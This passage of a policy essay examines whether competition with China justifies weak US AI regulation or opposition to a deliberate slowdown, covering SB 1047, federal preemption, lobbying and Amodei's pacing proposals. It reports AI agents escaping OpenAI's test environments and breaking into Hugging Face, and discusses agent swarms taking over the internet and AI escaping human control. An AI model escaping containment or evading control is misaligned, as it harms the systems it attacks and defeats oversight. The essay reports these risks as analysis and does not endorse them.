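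Companies also predict that rules will drive away talent and money, and they often cite Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, on whom Abiri relies, grants that digital rules impose costs on European firms, especially small ones. But she blames Europe's weakness in technology far more on shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Britain's experience fits her account. In one survey, 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, and the group that ran it pointed to shortages of specialist staff and growth capital. The government had put off its comprehensive AI bill, so the founders were not reacting to such a law.

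Abiri goes further, claiming that investment "flows toward regulated markets" and that good rules often speed up innovation. His own figures do not support the claim about investment. In 2024 the United States attracted $109 billion of private AI investment and China $9.3 billion, although China had stricter AI rules. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that rules repel investors.

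His evidence from environmental law is weaker than he claims. He writes that a meta-analysis of 58 international studies confirmed that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. The work he cites, *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018), pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. Some estimates were positive and others negative, and the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Benefits were more likely for states or countries than for single firms or industries.

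Abiri may have mixed up two papers. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did pool 58 papers and found a positive effect overall, but its subject was green innovation. Unsurprisingly, companies invent cleaner technology when the law penalises dirty technology. By analogy, AI safety rules might lead to better safety tools, but not necessarily to stronger models.

His other examples have problems too:

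| What Abiri cites | Why it proves less than he claims |
|---|---|
| IBM cut the time it takes to clear outside data by 58% after adopting standards for recording where data come from | These are IBM's own figures, and the standards came from industry |
| British financial firms in a "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, won approval 40% faster than usual | The comparison is with the regulator's normal process, not with having no regulator |
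| The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 | Ten months is longer than the gap he describes between American and Chinese models |
| 57% of institutional investors called clear rules the main driver of growth | The survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies |
| In a mathematical model of AI policy, minimal regulation never served consumers best | The model measured consumers' welfare, not a country's lead over a rival |

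The companies have no better evidence that regulation would cause a long delay. Most American AI laws are too new to have a track record, so both sides rely on evidence from banking, medicine and pollution control. Duties to plan, test and disclose would most likely delay the largest developers only slightly, while a duty to wait for approval could delay them by months.

### Does speed without rules make a country safer?

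The idea that the strongest country is the safest has a long history. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued in the 1960s that a much stronger side does not need to fight to get what it wants. Applied to AI, the idea is that the leading country gains better intelligence, cyber operations and military planning, and that each advantage helps it win the next.

A lead in AI is worth much less if rivals can steal it. Abiri notes that an intruder took details of OpenAI's internal work in 2023, and that Meta's LLaMA model leaked the same year. A company in a hurry has reason to put off security measures that get in its researchers' way. A law requiring those measures would slow the company down but protect the country's lead, so someone who cares about beating China should probably support it.

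Weak oversight can also help attackers. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have warned that language models reduce the expertise needed to make biological weapons by supplying protocols and helping with troubleshooting. Abiri argues that such dangers will spread unchecked if governments drop requirements such as risk evaluations and screening of DNA orders.

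His own account of how quickly AI spreads weakens his argument. If a foreign or freely available model can match an American one within months, a safeguard that American law requires on the American model gives only months of protection. Abiri cites a Russian intelligence unit, whose officers would not obey an American statute, that adapted a language model to mass-produce fake accounts, according to the Justice Department.

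Rules that apply outside AI development should last longer. A company that makes DNA to order can screen requests whichever model the customer used, and a social media platform can label fake images wherever they come from. Most of the remedies Abiri lists for disinformation are duties on platforms, so his evidence supports rules for platforms better than it supports rules for AI developers.

He also considers the drawbacks of speed without estimating its benefits. He writes that deregulation brings "no near-term security dividend", but he does not consider that faster developers might give defenders better tools for finding flaws in their own software. A government would need some estimate of both the drawbacks and the benefits before deciding.

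The security argument also applies only to some laws. Safety tests for powerful models have some bearing on biological weapons, but a law on AI in hiring and lending, like Colorado's, has almost none. Defenders of such a law have to rely on fairness, and opponents have to explain how requiring a bank to check its loan software would help China.

### SB 1047 and OpenAI's requests

SB 1047 was an early test of the race with China as an argument against a state law. The bill, from State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Developers would have had to be able to shut down the models they controlled, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen this requirement.

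Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, paid for the website that warned the bill would hand China the lead. In August 2024 OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill but supported federal regulation. In a passage quoted by NDTV, it said federal rules would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A day after OpenAI's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, asked the governor to veto the bill, calling its requirements premature and saying they would duplicate federal efforts.

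Wiener had found the weak point in OpenAI's letter, which was mostly about who should make the rules. A federal duty to test models would slow an American company, and help a Chinese competitor, just as much as a California one. The burden of complying with many different laws would have been a better objection, but in 2024 there was no patchwork of such laws. By Transformer's account, SB 1047 was the first American proposal to require safety tests of powerful models before release.

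Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give people a "false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology" because it covered only large, expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) does not include China among the reasons it reports from his message. Near the start of the message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, which gives him a reason to listen to them that does not depend on China.

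OpenAI gave China a much larger part in its March 2025 response to the White House's request for advice on an AI Action Plan, warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer found that the submission mentioned China more than 30 times and appealed to the rivalry in every policy proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. It also wanted relief from state laws, which it said could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked directly for federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

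Competition with China supports some of these requests better than others. Computing power matters to both countries' developers, so the rivalry is at least relevant to building data centres. Paying authors for copyrighted work would cost OpenAI money, but the race argument applies only if it would also significantly delay the United States. The request about state laws also depends on evidence of delay, which is missing throughout the argument.

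The administration's plan, published that summer, discouraged states from regulating AI, as the companies had hoped. Their submissions do not fully explain the administration's approach, because Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, before any of them were sent.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Abiri writes that supporters said the United States would lose the AI arms race without this moratorium. That month the Republican senator Ted Cruz held a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

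The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2025) explains that senators saw the moratorium would remove state rules with no federal ones to replace them. Senators largely agreed about China. At the May hearing, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had also said that "we want to win against China".

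The vote makes opposition to preemption look broader than it was. Within months the White House and Republican leaders tried to put a pause on state laws into the annual defence bill. That failed too, Roll Call (2025) reported, and Trump signed his executive order the same week. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he used the powers he had:

- Lawsuits: the attorney general would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
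- Money: states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- Federal rules: the communications regulator would consider a national disclosure standard that overrode conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
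- Legislation: Trump's advisers would draft a law to override state AI laws, but leave alone otherwise lawful ones on child safety, on most data centre matters and on the states' own use of AI.

Trump spared state laws on chatbots for children, even though these laws would also help China if any burden on AI companies does. He evidently thought that some protections were worth some loss of speed, and state legislators who passed other protections made the same kind of judgement.

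The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026 in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts expected slow progress because the Commerce Department would have to refer a law to the Justice Department, which would then have to sue and persuade a judge to block it. The Commerce Department's review of state laws was due by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

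On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. One of its officials said that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers to innovation". The department's legal claim, however, was that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintentional disparities between groups while allowing discrimination meant to promote diversity. Colorado's legislators repealed the law three weeks later.

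Congress has since sought a compromise. The administration published a National AI Legislative Framework in March, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

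In September Senate negotiators went further, with a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft would address the complaint about fifty different state rulebooks, but the single federal one would not be light. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation.

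Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Safety campaigners want the new Congress to pass an AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Incident Reporting Act. Interest in such bills grew after outages in November at Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration, although the Trump administration insists that the incidents were not linked. Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

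The state laws therefore stand unless a court blocks them. From January, Republicans will need Democratic votes to override the states, and Democrats will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to impose new federal duties. A trade like the one in the September draft is the most obvious way for either party to pass a law.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Companies that would have to obey the rules pay for much of the campaigning against them. Transformer describes Andreessen Horowitz's website and also the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that has received money from Meta. The group ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China in 2025, and its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading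 the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend without limit). It raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

These companies and investors would save money and avoid lawsuits if state laws were preempted. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* called the December order a policy win for technology leaders who had pressed for preemption. The other side also has funders. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also funded a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices.

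Meta would profit from a moratorium whether or not state laws help China, so its profit is not evidence about whether they do. Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Companies' estimates of how long a law would delay a model warrant similar caution, since only the company knows its own schedule. Legislators could ask for the records behind such estimates.

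Campaigners have good reason to mention China even when it adds little to their argument. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate's vote on the moratorium shows that this is not always true.

### Beating China by regulating

Some people who want to beat China conclude that America needs more rules. Autumn Dorsey's commentary for Heritage is the fullest version from the right, where most support for preemption is found. Her reasoning runs like this:

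1. The country that wins is the one whose people and businesses use AI most, not the one that invents it first.
2. The Chinese government can order people to use AI, but the American government has to persuade them.
3. Americans will use AI more if they trust it, and they will trust it more if laws govern it.

Dorsey supports the last step with surveys. In one, 81% of people said that laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI. She adds that only about 10% of American businesses had adopted AI. But people often use products they say they distrust, and a business probably cares more about whether a tool works and saves money. The surveys show that rules would be popular, but not that they would increase use.

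She also wrongly assumes that China has less AI oversight than America. China's rules are stricter, which helps her argument. She reports that 83% of people in China see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States, so the public is more optimistic in the country with stricter rules. The rules may have little to do with this, since censorship and decades of rapid growth could also explain the optimism. The figure also weakens her point about compulsion, because a government has little need to force a technology on people who already like it.

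Dorsey and David Sacks both see competition with China as a contest over whose technology gets used. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He expects light rules to spread American products, while she expects them to put customers off. Wanting to beat China is therefore not enough to settle how strict the rules should be. Comparing how quickly businesses adopt AI in states with strong and weak laws would provide better evidence.

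Her proposal is easier to accept than her theory of trust. She wants Congress to pass federal standards first and override conflicting state laws afterwards. Companies would get the single set of rules they want, and the public would never be without rules. Her best reason for keeping state laws in the meantime is that states are already acting against chatbots that encourage self-harm or produce sexual content for minors. Parents would want those laws even if every American already trusted AI.

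## The claim that a slowdown would hand advanced AI to China

A deliberate slowdown is meant to delay American companies, so its opponents don't have to show that it would, as they do with an ordinary AI law. They can go straight to what China would do in the meantime. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026).

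This is the race argument, "Do not let China win", applied to frontier AI itself. It needs four premises:

1. China is racing for the same goal, AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work.
2. China is close enough to get there first.
3. China would keep going if America slowed down.
4. A Chinese win would be worse than the dangers of moving fast.

### The debate over pacing in 2026

The pressure for a slowdown came from inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That summer AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from OpenAI's test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour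 by its agents, as Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026).

Amodei had written in January that stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

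His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also said democracies could slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*.

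Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported Amodei's call for pacing. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that Congress must resist an emergency moratorium because "China will overlap us". Amodei had not asked for a moratorium and had written that pacing did not mean halting training. Johnson's objection applied better to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a pause. Johnson did propose a closed meeting between AI executives and policymakers to work out a balance.

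In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). By October he was still criticising "alarmism" but accepted that more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026).

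Trump and President Xi Jinping had meanwhile begun to talk about AI, though neither offered to slow down. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that they also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

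On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for American legislation that included a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build AI safely. The last two reasons do not depend on China. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he said a week later that he would back a verifiable global freeze that included China. On that account, his main objection is to America pausing alone.

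### Is China racing for the same goal?

Chinese official documents give little support to the idea that the state is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Transformer found that the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, partly to cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious. The Chinese term also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a goal to race towards.

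Spending also suggests that China is not running a state project to build AGI. Zhipu AI, one of the country's best-known developers, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need. Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" therefore looks weak nine years later.

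Public plans are imperfect evidence because a government would leave a secret programme out of them. Taking scarce advanced chips from the companies that depend on them would be harder to hide.

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the state's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to reach AGI. Other leading figures doubt the American route to it. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world, and Zhu is sceptical that ever larger language models will achieve it.

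The premise that China is racing to build advanced AI is true in a weaker form. Chinese companies build the most capable models they can afford, and a model meant for offices and factories may also be good at finding security flaws, even if its makers did not intend that. This is enough to worry a defence ministry, but it does not show that the Chinese government sees AI development as a race with a finish line. A government that does not see it that way has less reason to speed up when a rival slows down.

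### How large is the American lead, and would it last?

In June 2026, David Sacks warned against overregulation, saying the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Parrack, who accepts the safety case for pacing, also puts the lead in research at a few months. The disagreement is therefore less about the size of the lead than about what policy should follow from it.

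It is harder to say how much a six-month lead matters. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, points out that one country can have the best model while the other has more AI at work in its factories and hospitals. He thinks the advantage that matters in a conflict is a specific gap that the other side cannot counter. If China could attack American infrastructure with AI and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, that would be a grave advantage, unlike a lead of a few points on a general test.

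The lead is also easy to lose. Developers can train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), and spies can steal a model or the methods behind it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by these means, and he cites RAND research that found the leading companies were not on course to secure themselves against a state. A law requiring security measures could therefore protect the lead, and so could a slowdown if companies used the time to secure themselves.

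Parrack thinks the more durable advantage is computing power, where he puts America's lead at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. At that rate, a company that gave up three months of its lead could regain that time in a little over three months at full speed. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail, for instance if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not, or if chip controls collapsed.

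If American companies could do research almost twice as fast, as estimated, their lead should have grown steadily, yet it is still a matter of months. Either the estimate is too high, or catching up is much easier than leading because Chinese developers can learn from what American companies have already released. In the second case, delaying American releases would slow China too.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

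Suppose an American company finishes a much stronger model while it is six to nine months ahead of its best Chinese competitor, and a new law makes it wait 60 to 90 days before using the model in its own research. On the simplest assumptions, the company loses all of that time and China does not slow at all. A 60-day wait would then use up 22% of a nine-month lead, and a 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead.

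How much China gains from a slowdown depends on where its progress comes from. Chinese developers who do all their own research gain the full 60 or 90 days of delay. Those who mainly learn from American models cannot copy a model until they can access it, so releasing it 90 days late also delays their copy by 90 days, and the gap stays the same.

| What happens during the wait | 60 days, nine-month lead | 90 days, six-month lead |
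|---|---|---|
| China does all its own research | 22% of the lead | 50% of the lead |
| Half of China's progress depends on American releases, which come out later | 11% | 25% |
| All of it depends on American releases, which come out later | 0% | 0% |
| American models come out on time, but their makers cannot use them in research | 22% or more | 50% or more |

The bottom row shows a weakness in the proposal. Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from using a new model to improve later ones, but it would not by itself stop the company from selling it. A Chinese developer with an ordinary account could then use an American model in its research while the company that built it could not. A government that wanted to protect the lead would have to delay the public release too, or make companies check who their customers are. Even that would not help if spies copied the model from the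 company's servers.

In another respect the simple calculation overstates the cost. A company that cannot use its newest model carries on with the previous one, so it loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it:

*days lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)*

If the new model would make research 1.2 times as fast, a 90-day wait uses up 15 days, or about 8%, of a six-month lead. If the model would double the speed of research, the wait uses up 45 days, or 25%. The loss therefore grows as AI does more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait is most needed.

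A law would repeat the wait for each new model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Two months is 22% to 33% of the lead Sacks described, and five months is 83% of a six-month lead. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, so a small estimate helps his case, and he stresses how uncertain the figures are.

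Anthropic has started with less. It is trying out a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed a training run. Lifland thinks a six-week delay of this kind sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

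So democracies seem able to keep their lead through one waiting period even if China is only six months behind, but a long series of them could use up most of the lead. Amodei hopes for more time, and wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" would allow companies to greatly reduce the risk. If democracies may slow only by the size of their lead, nine months is too short for that. They need a longer lead or an agreement with China, which helps to explain why Amodei combines his slowdown with tighter controls on chips.

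### Would China keep going?

In January Amodei assumed that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if companies in democracies slowed down. He saw no way to enforce an agreement on something with so much economic and military value. Beijing's reaction to his September essay seemed to support his view. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Chinese officials dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

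Beijing had reason to be suspicious. The same essay proposed restrictions on China that Amodei believed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a commentator whom the state-run paper consulted, called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while treating its progress as a threat. A Chinese official could reasonably read the plan as asking China to accept permanent second place, so refusing it would not show that China would also refuse a deal on equal terms.

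Chinese leaders worry about AI, though often about different dangers. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart, and mentions an essay on the subject by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin. A government with that fear may agree to limits on dangerous uses without wanting slower progress. At the Washington summit, Xi took a more measured tone than Trump and said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

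Xi gave up little by saying this, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the country ahead. But because of Trump's position, the United States has not offered China a mutual slowdown, so the premise that China would refuse one is untested.

Most campaigners for a pause want a mutual one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) quotes Pause AI, the most radical group it discusses, as asking for a treaty with enforcement that China would also sign. Lifland would have America pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. His plan is riskier than Amodei's, because the pause would use up part of America's lead before anyone knew whether China would respond.

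A treaty would have to let each side check the other. The blog Continuations notes that the United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other but still reached agreements on nuclear weapons. It suggests that even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay, because AI that improves itself needs a huge amount of additional computing capacity. Inspectors could find large data centres by their size and electricity use, but would have much more trouble telling whether the computers inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A limit on building new data centres would therefore be easier to enforce than a limit on what companies do in existing ones.

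### A coalition with a lead, or a dangerous fiction?

Amodei has long argued that democracies should negotiate from strength. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente strategy", in which allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then either become democracies and share the economic benefits of AI or face a stronger military alliance. His 2026 essays call for care instead of speed, but keep the chip controls and the coalition. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic still holds that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in developing and deploying AI.

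Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at the University of Cambridge, calls the story of a US-China race to "decisive strategic advantage" a "dangerous fiction". Decisive strategic advantage means a lead so large that nobody could ever overturn it. He does not deny that the two countries compete, but he argues that American policymakers have attributed to Beijing a goal it has not adopted, and that by racing towards it they could persuade Beijing to adopt it.

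There is some anecdotal evidence that American talk of a race weakens advocates of AI safety in China. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark shows how Chinese opponents of safety rules can use the race argument too, though one remark cannot show that American rhetoric changes Chinese policy.

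Amodei could reply that the danger does not depend on anyone's rhetoric, because if AI is as powerful as he expects, Beijing will see its military value for itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted this in 2024 in *The free world must prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", it would have a clear path to competing. As of March 2026, Beijing's five-year plan still promised only to explore AGI.

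Both men want some form of cooperation with China, but they disagree about whether an American lead makes it more likely, by giving Beijing a reason to bargain, or less likely, by destroying trust. The events of autumn 2026 are weak evidence for Amodei, who holds the first view, since Washington tightened its chip controls shortly before the Shenzhen meeting and still reached agreements there. But those agreements required little of either side, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Getting China to promise a slowdown would be a far harder test of his view.

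### Would a Chinese win be worse than the risks of speed?

Amodei gives two reasons for thinking that a Chinese lead would put the world in "grave danger". Projects linked to the Communist Party would run the safety risks that he says American companies are carefully preventing. If they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that authoritarians could use superintelligence for "world conquest, and to enforce total control internally".

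The fear of total control has a basis in how repression works. Dictators need soldiers, police officers, censors and informers, who get tired, take bribes, feel sympathy or change sides. In Xinjiang, by one official's account, overworked staff cut corners on the police platform's checks. AI that did the checks itself would not cut corners. If AI could also replace the people who guard prisons and break up protests, a government could survive the defections that have brought down others. Nothing yet known about Chinese surveillance comes close to this, but such a government would do far more harm than an ordinary dictatorship because it might never lose power.

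An American lead would do little to stop Beijing from using AI on its own people. Beijing can do so with models a year behind America's, whether or not American companies slow down. The race argument therefore depends on the danger reaching other countries, and here its reasoning has gaps. Bauschard points out that drones also take minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, so a better model does not by itself lead to military domination. He also cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Racing to prevent Chinese domination could therefore help start a war.

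Companies and countries other than China could also use AI to gain lasting control. In January Amodei named AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres, know best how to use frontier models, and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His worst case, a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that can see everything anyone does or says, could come from any country, judging by the list of his fears in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*. Democracies have courts and elections, but they also depend on officials who refuse unlawful orders. A government in either Washington or Beijing would lose that restraint if it could replace those officials with obedient software.

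The risk of falling behind China has to be weighed against the dangers of moving fast. Bauschard points out that Amodei fears AI systems that escape human control, yet assumes when he discusses China that the same systems will obey whichever government builds them. If they do not, a country could win the race and still lose control of its own AI. The comparison then depends on how much a slowdown would change each risk. Suppose it cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 7% and raised the chance of Chinese domination from 5% to 6%. The slowdown would be worthwhile unless Chinese domination were more than three times as bad as losing control. Nobody knows the real figures, and someone who believes permanent dictatorship is the worst possible outcome could reasonably weigh the risks differently.

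Amodei's point about safety in Chinese projects is the best reason for limiting a slowdown. If America stopped for years and China did not, Chinese companies would build the most dangerous systems, and the world could face both risks at once. The point is weaker against a slowdown that stays within the American lead, which Amodei had proposed when Trump turned him down.

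## Whether the comparison changes opinion and policy

In September 2026, President Trump cited China when he rejected a slowdown, but politicians do not always give their real reasons. A senator who opposes a law because it would cost a local company money may cite China instead because that sounds better. To show that an appeal to China changed a policy, a researcher needs evidence that the decision would have gone differently without it.

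Timing is the easiest evidence to find that the comparison with China influenced policy, but also the weakest. Trump gave the US lead over China as his reason on the day he called off his AI order in May 2026, but the timing would fit any other pressure on him that week equally well. Legal texts can be stronger evidence because their wording sometimes shows what the drafters had in mind, as "trustworthiness" does in the first European ban on social scoring. Votes are most useful as evidence when legislators abandon a position they held before hearing the comparison.

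It also helps to look at similar countries where the appeal carries less weight. Britain has no lead over China to protect, yet its government also put off a comprehensive AI law, so governments can hesitate over regulation for other reasons. None of this is as good as an experiment in which researchers randomly choose who hears a message. Researchers can't run such an experiment on the passage of a law, but they can with voters and, up to a point, with legislators.

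### The 2019 experiment on arms-race messages

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested the race argument on the American public. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures funded the study. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the adult population in age, gender, race and education. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, the researchers registered their analysis in advance, which guards against selecting the most favorable results afterwards.

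Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. A quarter of the sample read nothing more. The others each read one of three further messages, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* reproduces:

- Nationalist: some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo from a White House security official compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
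- War risk: the two countries might rush out military AI that they could not understand or control, which could cause a nuclear accident. Elon Musk warned that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
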